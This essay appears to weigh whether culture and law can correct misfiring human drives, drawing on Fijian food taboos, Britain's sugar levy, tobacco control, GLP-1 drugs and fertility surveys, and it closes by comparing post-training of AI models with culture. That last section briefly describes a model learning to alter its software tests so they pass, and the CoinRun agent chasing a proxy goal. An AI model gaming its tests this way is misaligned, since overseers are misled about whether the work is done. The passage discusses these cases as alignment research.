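If genes adapt too slowly, culture might adapt instead. Groups with harmful customs could die out or copy their neighbours, leaving customs better suited to survival. Robin Hanson thinks this process once worked well but has since broken down. Contraception and the pursuit of status may explain why drives misfire, but they don't explain why culture has failed to compensate, which is the subject of Hanson's argument.

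Hanson sets out the argument in *Our Big Oops*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly and had little to do with one another. War, famine and disease often destroyed them, and neighbouring cultures replaced those that went wrong. Since then, most of these cultures have merged into nations, and national elites have come to share a single global culture. Cultures now rarely die, because of peace and wealth. The environment also changes faster, and activists alter norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Technology and business still improve quickly because one firm can try something new by itself. But a person can't easily change a shared norm alone, and Hanson thinks such norms now drift.

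In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists nine habits that may have misfired. Besides contraception, the examples include pensions, which replace children as support in old age, and crowded cities, which make the world seem overpopulated. Hanson estimates that culture would now take about 5.5 times as long as it once did to correct such errors, or 275 years instead of 50. To get this number, Hanson asked five language models for an estimate and took the middle answer. One reader objected that language models are most likely to make things up when asked original questions like this one. Nobody has measured how quickly cultures corrected themselves in the past or how quickly they do so now, so the number is best read as an illustration of Hanson's view.

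The argument doesn't depend on that figure, but *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* raises another objection. It argues that if the Amish or Haredim replace everyone else, cultural selection will have worked as it always has. Hanson claims to look at culture from outside, yet he worries about losing innovation and liberal values, which matter to people inside one particular culture. On this reading, his complaint is that the wrong culture will win, which needs no theory of cultural evolution. The objection seems right about what selection does, though whether the outcome would be good is a separate question.

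Hanson answers part of it in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, another Overcoming Bias post. If a group like the Amish did inherit the world, they would become rich, peaceful and uniform too, and their norms would start to drift as ours have, unless they were better at resisting change. The fall in family size among Ohio's Amish gives this some support, since it began while they were still a tiny minority. But a group that had kept its norms intact through several centuries of contact with a richer society would have passed an unusually severe test of its ability to resist change.

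In the same post, Hanson doubts that selection on inherited family size will reverse the decline, because it didn't save ancient Greece or Rome. A commenter who co-wrote the 2018 forecast replied that any cultural explanation of a long decline has to show how culture can keep outweighing an effect that accumulates in every generation. The ancient comparison may also be weaker than it looks. If family size was barely heritable before the demographic transition, as the Danish twin data suggest, selection would have had little effect on it in Rome.

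Hanson's account also competes with a simpler one. A single world culture could have lowered births in all 16 of the Indian groups where they fell, but so could better child survival, wages for women and the rising cost of education. Testing these explanations would require groups that face similar economic conditions but differ in how much they share the global culture. Israel comes close, because Haredi and secular families live under the same government and often in the same cities. The Haredi, who are more isolated, have about three times as many children. This supports Hanson's belief that insularity protects old norms, but it doesn't show that cultural selection used to be faster.

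Hanson considers three remedies in *Nature, Culture, Or Law?*, also on Overcoming Bias. Societies could wait for selection, try to change their norms directly, or use laws, such as one paying parents a share of their children's future taxes. Hanson adds that laws need cultural support both to pass and to last. A government trying to copy Amish birth rates would have particular trouble finding that support, because it would have to ask most citizens to give up secondary school, careers and much of their contact with the outside world.

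## Have culture and institutions corrected other drives?

A government that wants more births often has to ask people to have children they don't want. The drives to eat poisonous fish and sugar and to smoke should be easier to correct, because people would rather not be ill and many already wish they ate or smoked less. If culture and law can correct these drives, something about having children must make birth rates harder to raise. Otherwise, the weak record of birth policies is not unusual.

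### Food taboos in Fiji

On Yasawa, one of Fiji's outer islands, people get most of their protein from reef fish. A microscopic organism living among algae produces ciguatera toxins, which build up along the food chain and end up in some large fish. The toxins have no taste, so an appetite for fish doesn't help people avoid them. Poisoning causes diarrhoea, joint pain and a burning feeling when cold water touches the skin. The toxins can also harm a fetus and pass into breast milk.

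Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied food taboos in three Fijian villages. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 percent had had fish poisoning at least once. When the researchers asked the villages' mothers about 17 foods, at least 87 percent said that a pregnant woman must not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle, all of which can be toxic. Fewer than 5 percent named staples such as yams. For nursing mothers, who need more food, only 52 percent ruled out shark and 30 percent turtle, the least toxic of the five.

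To find out whether the taboos worked, Henrich and Henrich asked 75 women about their 269 pregnancies and any poisoning they remembered. The women's chance of poisoning was 7 percent in a normal year, 4.3 percent in a year of pregnancy and 2.7 percent in a year of nursing. Many of them can't bear the smell of any fish in early pregnancy, so the last 28 weeks are a fairer test of the taboos. The rate then was 4.8 percent, still about 30 percent below normal.

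This compares each woman with herself, but she may have changed other habits during those years. Comparing women who kept the taboos with women who broke them would have been better, but hardly anyone broke them. Henrich and Henrich therefore don't regard the cause as settled. Nursing mothers reported more cravings for food, including fish, and still had the lowest rate of poisoning, which is some evidence that the taboos protected them.

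Hardly any of the women had worked out the danger for themselves. *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (2010), a supplement to the paper, reports that only 4 percent mentioned direct experience, while 77 percent had learned the taboos from their mothers and 61 percent from their grandmothers. In two of the villages, almost a quarter also named "wise women", whom people respect for their knowledge of medicinal plants and childbirth. The women agreed that the fish were bad for the baby but not on how the fish harmed it. The suggested effects included rough skin from shark and smelly joints from moray eel. Most expected the community to be angry with a woman who broke a taboo, but nobody expected anything worse than a scolding.

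A rule like this could have spread the way arrow designs do. If women who avoided the toxic fish had healthier children, and others copied them, the taboo would have become common without anyone knowing about the toxin. Henrich and Henrich's evidence on whom women learn from today fits this account, but it can't show how the taboos began. The taboos are at least several decades old, since an anthropologist recorded similar ones at the other end of Fiji in the early 1930s.

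People can pass on a harmful rule in the same way. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites studies from Asia and Africa in which pregnant women avoid milk, eggs and fruit, and become undernourished as a result. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* reports that mothers in Indonesian fishing households hand down taboos that keep nutritious fish from infants. Even on Yasawa, about a fifth of women thought it was forbidden during pregnancy to eat freshwater eels, which are harmless but look like morays.

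### A tax on sugary drinks

The human appetite for sweetness evolved when sweet food was usually fruit, and cheap sugar now misdirects it. In March 2016 the British government announced a levy on companies that make or import soft drinks. From April 2018 they paid 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml and 18p on drinks with 5 to 8 grams. Drinks with less than 5 grams were exempt, so companies could avoid the levy by changing their recipes, and they had two years to do so before it took effect.

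Many manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks after the UK announced a levy on sugary soft drinks. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, tracked the drinks on sale on supermarket websites. By February 2019, the share with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml was 33.8 percentage points lower than earlier trends implied. Exempt fruit juices and milk drinks changed little, which makes the levy the likely cause. Drinks in the top tax band cost 7.5p a litre more, less than a third of the tax. The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* reports that average sugar in the drinks covered by the levy fell 47 percent between 2015 and 2024.

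The effect on what people bought is harder to estimate. According to *Soft Drinks Bottling Line*, a 2026 report from Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies, the levy cut purchases by about 18 kilocalories per person per day, and nearly 80 percent of this came from new recipes. But Rogers, Cummins and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in household purchasing of soft drinks*, found that by November 2019 the levy had reduced the sugar each household bought in soft drinks by only 7.5 grams a week, or 2.6 percent, which is about 2 kilocalories per person per day. Sugar purchases had actually fallen by 55 grams per household per week since the levy was announced, but Rogers and colleagues attribute most of this to a decline that had already begun. If that decline would have slowed without the levy, their estimate is too low.

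By both estimates, people drank about as much as before. Poorer households, which had bought the most sugar, cut their sugar purchases by 14 percent, and households with children cut theirs by almost as much. There was no sign that people bought more sweets instead.

The evidence on obesity is weaker still. English schools measure about a million children a year, and *Associations between trajectories of obesity prevalence in English primary school children* (Rogers, Cummins and colleagues, 2023) compared the results with the trend before the levy was announced. Among girls aged 10 and 11, obesity was 1.6 percentage points lower than the trend predicted, and 2.4 points lower in schools in the poorest areas. There was no overall change among boys of that age or children aged 4 and 5. Average obesity among the older girls still rose, from 17.3 to 17.9 percent, so at best the levy slowed the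 increase. It is also odd that only girls benefited, since boys consume more sugary drinks. A 2026 review, *Breaking the obesity-cancer link*, calls the effect on obesity in the whole population "limited and debated".

The levy also gave companies a proxy of their own, because they saved tax by getting below 5 grams whether or not this made anyone healthier. Soft drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams rose from 2 to 10 percent of litres sold. In 2028 the government will lower the threshold to 4.5 grams and include milk-based drinks. IFS expects these changes to remove just 0.3 kilocalories per person per day, partly because companies can again avoid the tax with a small recipe change.

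### Smoking

Nobody evolved a drive to smoke, but nicotine acts on brain systems that evolved to make food and company rewarding. The decline in smoking is probably the greatest success culture and institutions have had in correcting such a misdirected drive. In the United States, the share of adults who smoked fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 11 percent in the early 2020s. Brazil raised cigarette taxes, required bold warnings and banned much tobacco marketing. *The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model* (Levy, de Almeida and Szklo, 2012) reports that the share there fell from 34.8 percent in 1989 to 22.4 percent in 2003.

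*Italy SimSmoke* finds substantial evidence that higher taxes, smoke-free laws, advertising bans and media campaigns reduce adult smoking, especially in combination. It also finds growing evidence that health warnings and help with quitting reduce it. Taxes probably contributed most. A higher price affects every smoker at every purchase and deters teenagers, who have little money, before they become addicted.

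Dividing the credit more exactly is difficult because governments usually adopted several measures within a few years. Researchers often estimate each measure's share with simulations, but the results partly reflect the assumptions built into them. The Korean model in *Modeling the future of tobacco control* had direct local evidence only for the effect of price, and took the effects of the other policies from earlier studies and interviews with experts. Norms must also have mattered, but their effects are hard to separate from those of the laws. A ban on smoking in restaurants, for example, protects other diners and also means children see fewer adults smoke.

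The appetite for nicotine has not disappeared. Levy, Yuan and Li (2018) note in *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* that Americans' use of smokeless tobacco, such as chewing tobacco, fell until 2002 and has since risen.

### Drugs that reduce hunger

GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide and tirzepatide, reduce appetite directly, whereas taboos, taxes and smoking bans leave the underlying appetite unchanged. The drugs imitate a gut hormone that makes people feel full. In trials, people taking them lost 15 to 20 percent of their body weight, far more than diet and exercise programmes usually achieve.

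Many people stop taking them because of side effects or cost. *Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss Require Structured Dietetic* *Care?* cites a study in which 53.6 percent had stopped within a year and 72.2 percent within two. Budini, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, combined six randomized trials, with 3,236 participants, to find out what happens next. Their results fit the curve

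share of lost weight regained = 75.3% × (1 − e<sup>−0.0302*t*</sup>),

where *t* is the number of weeks since the last dose. After 52 weeks this gives 60 percent. Someone who went from 100 kilograms to 85 would therefore be back to about 94 a year after stopping. The curve levels off at about 96 kilograms, but no trial in the analysis followed people for much more than a year, so the lasting benefit of 4 kilograms is a projection.

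The best evidence comes from trials in which everyone first took the drug, and researchers then randomly switched some participants to a placebo. *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* reports that those who came off tirzepatide gained 14.0 percent in a year, and those who came off semaglutide gained 6.9 percent in 48 weeks. In the tirzepatide trial, participants who stayed on the drug lost another 5.5 percent. Fading motivation is unlikely to explain the regain, because it should have affected both groups.

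Not everyone regains the weight. Budini and colleagues describe one study in which patients kept to a low-carbohydrate diet after stopping their medication and regained almost nothing. They also describe patients who reduced their dose gradually without gaining weight, although many of them never stopped completely.

### Which corrections last?

In the trials, the drugs suppressed hunger only while people took them, and most of the weight returned after they stopped. Changing the drive itself therefore doesn't seem to last longest, even though a less hungry person has less to resist.

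| Case | What people changed | What maintains the change | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fijian taboos | The norm | Older women's teaching, fear of a scolding | Untested |
| British drinks levy | The surroundings (recipes) and, less so, the price | The tax | Untested, since the levy is still in force |
| Tobacco control | The price, the surroundings and the norm | Taxes, bans and fewer smokers to copy | Largely untested |
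| GLP-1 drugs | The drive, while treatment lasts | Regular doses | People regain 60% of the lost weight in a year |

The drugs are the only case that has been tested directly, so we have to make educated guesses about the others. If Britain abolished its levy, companies might keep their new recipes, since customers have accepted them. But people like sugar as much as they did before, so a company that sold a sweeter drink might win customers from its rivals, who would then have a reason to do the same.

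Smoking policies may keep benefiting people who lived under them after the policies end. Someone who reaches 30 without smoking has no addiction to return to, and is unlikely to start because cigarettes become cheaper. But each new group of teenagers would face the lower price. After a cigarette tax ended, its benefit would therefore fade over decades, much more slowly than the benefit of a weight-loss drug fades after the last dose.

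A norm can outlast the people who started it, as long as others keep copying those who hold it. Bukama, one of the three Fijian villages, may eventually show how such a norm weakens. An exclusive resort opened on its land in 1992, and about 75 percent of the adults now work there. Women in Bukama still reported the taboos, but none said they had learned from wise women, and only 8 percent mentioned elders. Henrich and Henrich suggest that business success may have replaced traditional knowledge as a source of respect. If so, they expect agreement on the taboos to weaken over the next few generations, though nobody has yet tested this prediction.

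### What is missing in the case of births

The corrections that worked required little sacrifice. The forbidden fish make up about 17 percent of what Yasawa's spear fishers catch. Women can still eat the most common species, and they observe the taboos for a total of about seven years of their adult lives. A British teenager can drink a cola with less sugar and may not notice the difference. But a third child needs two decades of care, and there could be no similar substitute for having one.

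The levy also worked because companies could change a product for millions of customers without persuading any of them. Governments can make housing or childcare cheaper, but each couple still has to decide to have a baby. Romania's ban on abortion came closest to changing conditions for everyone at once, but people looked for ways around it because it blocked something they wanted. A pregnant woman on Yasawa has no such reason to evade the taboo, since she wants a healthy baby as much as the neighbours who would scold her for breaking it.

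A tax on cigarettes or sugar also brings in revenue while discouraging people from buying them, whereas a baby bonus costs the government more the better it works.

Some of these conditions do hold for people who want more children than they have. They share the government's aim, and childcare and payments can help them, though the effects are modest. But they too are surrounded by small families. On Yasawa, the most respected women help pass on the taboos, whereas admired people in most rich countries tend to have few children, except in groups such as the Amish and the Haredim.

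## Whose target would a correction restore?

Unlike the women who enforce Yasawa's food taboos, people who try to raise birth rates often have aims that parents don't share. Governments want workers, taxpayers or a stronger nation, and churches want members. Hardly anyone wants to spread a couple's genes as widely as possible, so any return to the target of selection would be a side effect.

### What the correctors want

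China's government used to punish couples for having too many children and now pays them to have more. Selection favoured the same thing throughout, but the government's needs changed. Ceauşescu likewise issued Decree 770 because he wanted a larger nation and workforce.

The United Nations Population Fund's *The fertility fallacy* (2025) reports that national leaders want more births partly so that future workers can sustain their economies. It adds that recruiting more women into paid work would be one of the most effective ways to relieve a labour shortage. A government could also admit immigrants or raise the pension age. If any of these costs less than raising the birth rate, a government that cares only about its workforce will choose it, and births will stay low.

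In *The Depopulation Panic*, the political demographer Jennifer Sciubba (2026) distinguishes this economic worry from the nativist fear that a nation will lose its identity if immigrants replace the missing workers. Nativists care whose children are born, and some care about ancestry. But they want a nation to last, which doesn't require any particular couple to leave as many descendants as possible. Stone and Brookes (2026) also appeal to national strength in *The Demographic Dead End*. They credit large families with building the United States and warn that its population could start shrinking in the 2050s.

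A child adds to a church's membership only if the child stays. A man who leaves the Amish and has eight children spreads his parents' genes as much as a brother who stays and has eight, but the church has lost him and probably all his children. A church can also grow without births. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, gained several thousand members in nineteenth-century America by converting adults and taking in orphans.

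Some people want to change morals more than birth rates. An essay in the newsletter From the New World argues that campaigners for more births should try to revive a public belief in virtue instead of relying on bonuses and tax credits. Its author thinks people marry, have children and fight in wars partly because they believe doing so makes them better people. On this view, a higher birth rate would be one result of a better society.

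Norms have no aims at all and spread simply because people copy them.

### One country, three targets

Suppose women in some country want 2.1 children on average and have 1.4, though most could have six or more. Every 1,000 women would then have 700 fewer children in total than they want. The table shows how five changes would affect three possible targets of a correction: a stable population, the families people want, and genetic fitness.

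| Change | Is the population stable in the long run? | Do people have the families they want? | Whose genes gain a larger share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap housing lets everyone have the number they want | Yes | Yes | Those of people who wanted the most children |
| Immigrants make up for the missing births | Yes | No | The immigrants' |
| People come to want 1.4 children | No | Yes | Nobody's in particular |
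| A ban on contraception raises births to 3 per woman | No, it grows | No, many have more than they want | Those of couples who can't get around the ban |
| One couple has ten children and nobody else changes | No | No | That couple's |

Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would choose the last row and want to be in that couple, but no government could offer everyone that place.

The policy in the first row satisfies both the government and the couples only because the people in this example want 2.1 children. Whether a real country could satisfy both depends on how many children its people want.

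### How many children do people want?

UNFPA and the polling company YouGov surveyed 14,000 adults in 14 countries, which together hold 37 percent of the world's people. Respondents most often wanted two children, according to UNFPA's *State of World Population 2025*. Among adults of reproductive age, 11 percent expected to have fewer children than they wanted and 7 percent expected to have more.

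UNFPA's (2025) press release combines these groups, reporting that one in five people expect not to have the number of children they want. This is a fair measure of how many people will be disappointed, but a poor guide to the birth rate, because fulfilling the two groups' wishes would change the rate in opposite directions. If everyone in these groups missed their desired number by one child, giving them all the number they wanted would add only 0.04 children per person across the sample. The balance between the groups varies by country. In Nigeria, where women have about five children, more than one in ten people expected to have more than they wanted.

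Among respondents over 50, 40 percent said they had not had the number of children they wanted. Some may have had more than they wanted, but the figure is high enough to suggest that younger people underestimate the obstacles they will face. More than half of all respondents named money as a barrier.

A larger survey followed in 2026, covering 108,926 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. UNFPA's *Young adults want relationships, children and hopeful futures* (2026) warns that the sample includes only internet users and doesn't represent any country's population. Of the respondents, 91 percent wanted at least one child, according to the Chinese news site 金羊网 in *联合国报告：世界正面临辜负下一代的风险* (2026). Among those aged 35 to 39, 23 percent of women and 26 percent of men had fewer children than they wanted, though some still had time to have more. UNFPA's *Findings Overview* (2026) adds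 that two children was the most common ideal in five of seven world regions, and larger families were more popular in the two regions covering most of sub-Saharan Africa.

The gap seems especially wide in South Korea. Seven in ten adults there consider two or more children ideal, but they have or plan to have an average of 1.07, according to a newspaper report by 이 (2026), *자녀 수 ‘이상과 현실’의 괴리… 둘은 낳고 싶지만 실제 ‘1.07명’*.

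### Is the gap real?

Stone and Brookes report that Americans want 2.4 children on average, while the total fertility rate (TFR) is just under 1.6, which suggests a gap of 0.8 children. Nandita Bajaj, who campaigns against pressure to have children, objects to this comparison in Resilience's *Are people really having fewer kids than they want?* (2026). The TFR exaggerates the shortfall while women are postponing births. For completed families, *Is U.S. fertility at an all-time low?* (Hays, 2026) reports that American women aged 40 to 44 had borne an average of 1.92 children by 2024, and that this average has stayed close to that level since 1990.

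Stone and Brookes expect completed families to shrink too. They find a correlation of 0.96 between the number of children a generation of women ends up having and the TFR when those women were about 25. But their data include a fall from seven children to two, which would produce a high correlation even if the TFR were a poor guide to small differences. Hays's figures include an exception. Women who turned 25 in 1976, when the TFR was 1.74, were in their early forties in the first half of the 1990s, when women of that age had about 2.0 children. If today's young women exceed the current rate by as much, they will have about 1.85. So Bajaj is right that the usual comparison is misleading, but a gap of about half a child would remain.

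Following the same women over time avoids this problem. *Late fertility intentions increase over time in Austria* compares how many children women intended to have at ages 34 to 36 with how many they had by their early forties. Women born in the 1950s fell short by about 0.14 children, and those born between 1970 and 1974 by 0.24. These gaps are modest, partly because the researchers asked so late. A woman who wanted three children at 22 but only one at 35 would not count as having fallen short if she had one.

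A harder problem is that people adjust their ideals to their lives. *Stability and change in personal fertility ideals among US women* treats stated ideals as a mixture of early goals and later adjustment to the number of children people have. A mother of three may be reluctant to say she wanted two, and a man with no children may come to think none was the right number. Some people have no definite ideal. *Infertility and Unrealized Ideal Family Size* uses a survey that asked people for their personal ideal number of children, and in some countries up to 13 percent of men and 7 percent of women didn't give one.

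A person's ideal family size also leaves out what they would give up to reach it. Someone can sincerely say that three children would be ideal and still prefer one child and a career to three children and no career. Whether this person has fewer children than they want depends on whether the conflict between children and career is avoidable. Cheap childcare might remove it, but a person who enjoys long periods of uninterrupted work would face it under almost any policy.

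Finally, other people influence what we want. Stone and Brookes surveyed 4,784 Americans aged 18 to 50 and found that young people with very helpful friends wanted almost one more child than those with unsupportive friends. Fans of celebrities with larger families also wanted slightly more children. These are only correlations, and people who like large families may choose their friends and favourite celebrities accordingly. But if examples do shape ideals, as the Brazilian soap operas suggest, a government could close the gap by changing how many children people want instead of helping them have that many.

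In *Freedom to Raise Children*, a paper for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, Dutta-Gupta opposes this. He proposes helping American women have the number of children they already want, which he considers the most ethical response to falling births and probably the most effective. His proposal is certainly easier to defend than a campaign to change how many children people want. Still, schools, employers and television have partly shaped what these women want, so their wishes are not independent of culture even if no one tries to change them.

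### Should anyone try to raise births?

The economists Spears and Geruso, in *After the Spike*, argue for more births but insist that nobody should have to become a parent. They expect the world's population to peak at about 10 billion within a few decades and then fall indefinitely unless birth rates rise. They don't name an ideal population size and argue only that the decline should stop somewhere. They say that large, connected societies have produced most of the progress people now enjoy, and that a shrinking world would have fewer people to make discoveries and share the cost of them. They also think it may be better in itself for more good lives to be lived.

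Bajaj replies that the world's population is still growing and that more people will do more ecological damage. Sciubba agrees with Spears and Geruso that depopulation will come too late to solve climate change. That timing argument is strong for carbon emissions over the next few decades, but weaker for forests and wildlife, which might benefit from a smaller population for centuries.

The campaign group Population Connection doubts that all the lives Spears and Geruso want to add would be good, since many children are still born into poverty. Its *Population collapse?* also points out that the decline in Spears's projections takes more than 2,000 years. But most of the fall would come early. At 1.6 children per woman, a population of 10 billion would drop below 2 billion in about six generations, or less than two centuries.

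Spears and Geruso compare family size to pollution, arguing that neither is a purely private decision because both affect everyone. But a polluter harms people who already exist, while a person who has no children at most fails to provide a benefit. If children benefit strangers, that is a good reason for strangers to help pay for them, but a much weaker reason to think that anyone owes society a child.

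In practice, Spears and Geruso want societies to make parenting easier. They note that people choose freely in both France and South Korea, yet the French birth rate is more than twice as high. This shows that free choice is compatible with very different birth rates, though French fertility is also below replacement.

Sciubba thinks they underestimate how others could use their argument. Once births become a public good, governments may treat having children as a civic duty. The earlier panic about overpopulation led to better access to contraception, but also to the forced sterilization of people in India and some 300,000 women in Peru. Romania's government used force to try to raise the birth rate.

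UNFPA rejects fertility targets and calls baby bonuses largely ineffective. Its verdict on bonuses is too sweeping, given the evidence from Spain and Russia, but its objection to targets doesn't depend on it. One in three adults in its 2025 survey had experienced an unintended pregnancy, and one in five had felt pressure to have a child they didn't want. In *The “real fertility crisis”?*, Population Connection considers these violations more serious than the shortage of wanted children and complains that journalists ignored them. Some of the fall in births is also welcome. Bajaj attributes much of the slight decline in completed family size in America to fewer teenage pregnancies, a change few people would want to reverse.

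People can worry about low birth rates without wanting a correction. In a 2025 Pew survey that Hays describes, 53 percent of Americans thought it would be bad for the country if fewer people had children, but 56 percent said the federal government should have no role in encouraging births. Prospective parents have other motives for having children. In UNFPA's 2026 survey, 80 percent rated the joy children bring as a key reason to have them, while government encouragement and the future workforce ranked near the bottom.

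None of these positions treats genetic fitness as valuable. Even someone who thinks the world is better with more people living good lives has no reason to care whose DNA those people carry.

### Does everyone need descendants?

Robin Hanson gives an indirect reason to care about what selection favors. People may not mind behaving in ways that selection disfavors, he writes on Overcoming Bias, but lineages that do so disappear. Anyone who wants to achieve something through a long line of descendants therefore needs that line to survive.

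The arithmetic supports him. If a community averages 1.4 children per woman, keeps all of those children and attracts no outsiders, each generation is two thirds the size of the last. After ten generations, a million people would have about 17,000 descendants to carry on whatever the community valued.

But this is a reason only for people whose aims depend on their descendants. A researcher who wants to cure a disease can finish the job, and a childless teacher can pass on a love of music to other people's children. The community in the example could maintain its size by recruiting one outsider for every two children born to it, as long as there were enough outsiders. Survival may also require a lineage to give up what it wanted to preserve. If a family that values scientific careers could last only by adopting Amish schooling, its descendants would not be scientists. Hanson's argument shows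 that survival is useful for many purposes, but not that it justifies every sacrifice.

### Knowing the target without wanting it

An evolutionary biologist can calculate which choices would spread her genes and still decide to have no children, without having misunderstood anything. She can explain why she has certain desires, but knowing this doesn't make her want to do what selection favoured.

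Knowledge changes behaviour more easily when it serves something people already want. A smoker who learns that cigarettes cause cancer has a reason to quit, because he wants to stay alive. Telling a father that he loves his daughter because such love once spread genes gives him no similar reason to donate sperm, since he wants his daughter to be happy and a hundred unknown children would do nothing for her.

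Even if selection gave people all their basic desires, they can reject its target by using some of those desires to judge the rest. Selection probably also favoured jealousy and a readiness to put relatives ahead of strangers, and people often resist both because they care about fairness or about the person they would hurt. If people had a reason to do whatever selection favoured, they would have a reason to give in to these impulses too.

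### When is it a mistake to miss a maker's target?

Natural selection never intended anything, but even if it had, departing from its intention would not in itself be a mistake. If parents spend twenty years raising their daughter in the hope that she will become a doctor, and she becomes a violinist instead, she has not made a mistake just by choosing differently. It would be different if she had promised to take over her father's practice and his patients were relying on her.

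A slow clock is different because it has no life or preferences of its own to consider. People made it to tell the time, so they can call it faulty for running slow.

By these standards, a couple who want two children but stop at one because they can't afford a larger flat have missed their own target. A couple who are happy with one child have not missed any target they accepted or owed to anyone. Their neighbours may still worry about a shrinking population and offer to share the cost of a second child, but the couple can refuse.

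The CoinRun agent ran past the coin, although its designers had built it to collect coins. There is no sign that the agent had any interest of its own in running to the right.

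## Is post-training to an AI what culture is to human drives?

The designers of the CoinRun agent knew what they wanted it to do, and they could retrain it when it did something else. Developers of language models do this routinely. They first train a model to predict text, then use post-training to change how it behaves. If pretraining resembles natural selection and post-training resembles culture, the record of baby bonuses, taboos and abortion bans may indicate how well post-training will work. Several writers on AI think this comparison pairs the wrong parts.

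### What stands for what

The simplest version of the analogy follows the order of events, matching pretraining to evolution and post-training to the culture that came later. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher who once led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution built the ability in. Developers can't repeat evolution, so they train a model to imitate internet documents, which gives it enough built-in knowledge for reinforcement learning to work.

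The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that DNA holds far too little information to specify every connection in a brain. He argued that evolution must therefore have supplied mainly a way of learning, and that people acquire their knowledge during their lives. Karpathy partly agreed but replied that pretraining gives a model both facts and general skills, such as learning a new task from examples in its prompt.

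Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for a different version in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly a person's abilities). The evolution analogy, as Byrnes defines it, has three parts. An automated search finds the AI's program, the search does most of the design work, and the finished program can think without the search still running, just as a person can think without further evolution. Byrnes doubts that all three will be true of human-level AI. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied how birds fly instead of evolving machines over generations. Automated search suits programs that take little computing power to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of computing power to run and rest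 on fairly simple principles, so people have written them.

Byrnes therefore compares the genome to the code that engineers write, learning over a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained model. Culture would then be part of the training data.

| In humans | If pretraining stands for evolution | If writing the code stands for evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Pretraining | Engineers choosing a learning algorithm and rewards |
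| Inherited drives | The pretrained model's tendencies | The rewards and the rest of the code |
| Culture | Post-training | Training data |
| Genetic fitness | Accurate prediction of text | What the engineers want |

The last row is a problem for the pretraining version of the comparison. A corrective layer pushes behaviour back toward the target of an earlier process, but developers use post-training to give a model a new target, not to make it better at predicting text. The comparison works better between two stages of post-training. Suppose developers reward a model for writing software that passes its tests, and the model learns to alter the tests. If they then train it to repair the software instead, they are pushing its behaviour back toward what the original reward was meant to produce.

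If the code stands for evolution, post-training is the last part of a lifetime of learning, like an apprenticeship after school, rather than a separate layer.

In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, places both pretraining and reinforcement learning between human evolution and human learning. His reason is that a model starts from random numbers and reads trillions of words, far more than any person, while a baby's brain already has much of its structure. Models also learn well from long instructions, he says, which makes pretraining look more like a search that produces a learner. Byrnes accepted that GPT-3, an early language model, was a learner in this sense, but doubted that it was the right kind for AGI.

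The choice partly depends on how much of human behaviour evolution built in, which psychologists have long disputed. The more it built in, the more evolution resembles pretraining. Byrnes, answering a question from CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), wrote that evolution mostly designed a way of learning and a set of rewards. He contrasted this view with that of Cosmides and Tooby's school, which gives learning during life a smaller role, and placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school.

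### Separate training runs

Quintin Pope objects to the evolution analogy on other grounds in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which also appeared as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* The essay responds to the fear of a "sharp left turn", a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew enormously in a short time, while human behaviour moved away from fitness.

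Pope attributes that growth to culture. Most of what other animals learn dies with them, but people pass some of it on. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years, while evolution takes one step per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning survives in culture, culture takes

1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

steps for each step of evolution. Treating the two kinds of step as equal is crude, though Pope thinks it favours evolution. In his view, developers have no comparable store of wasted learning to release, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model.

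Pope's other argument, which bears more directly on birth rates, is that each person learns afresh, rather than learning on the savanna and then moving to the city. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore like two separate training runs on different data. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, finished its training before the researchers moved the coin. Pope concludes that we can infer little from low birth rates about how a trained AI will behave in new conditions.

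This describes the kibbutz children well. They inherited a rule for learning whom to avoid as a partner, and their unusual upbringing supplied different data. But the rule still served fitness in one setting and not in the other. Similarly, AI developers could reuse the same rewards on new data and get a model with different goals, which could happen whenever they build a successor model. So Pope's argument makes human evolution a poor guide to a finished model, but evolution may still be a guide to training methods that developers reuse.

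Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, similarly argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that if the outcome depends on the details of the data and the training, developers who keep changing both have little reason to feel safe. He adds that it would have been reassuring about AI if people had turned out to be devoted to spreading their genes, so it must be at least slightly worrying that they are not.

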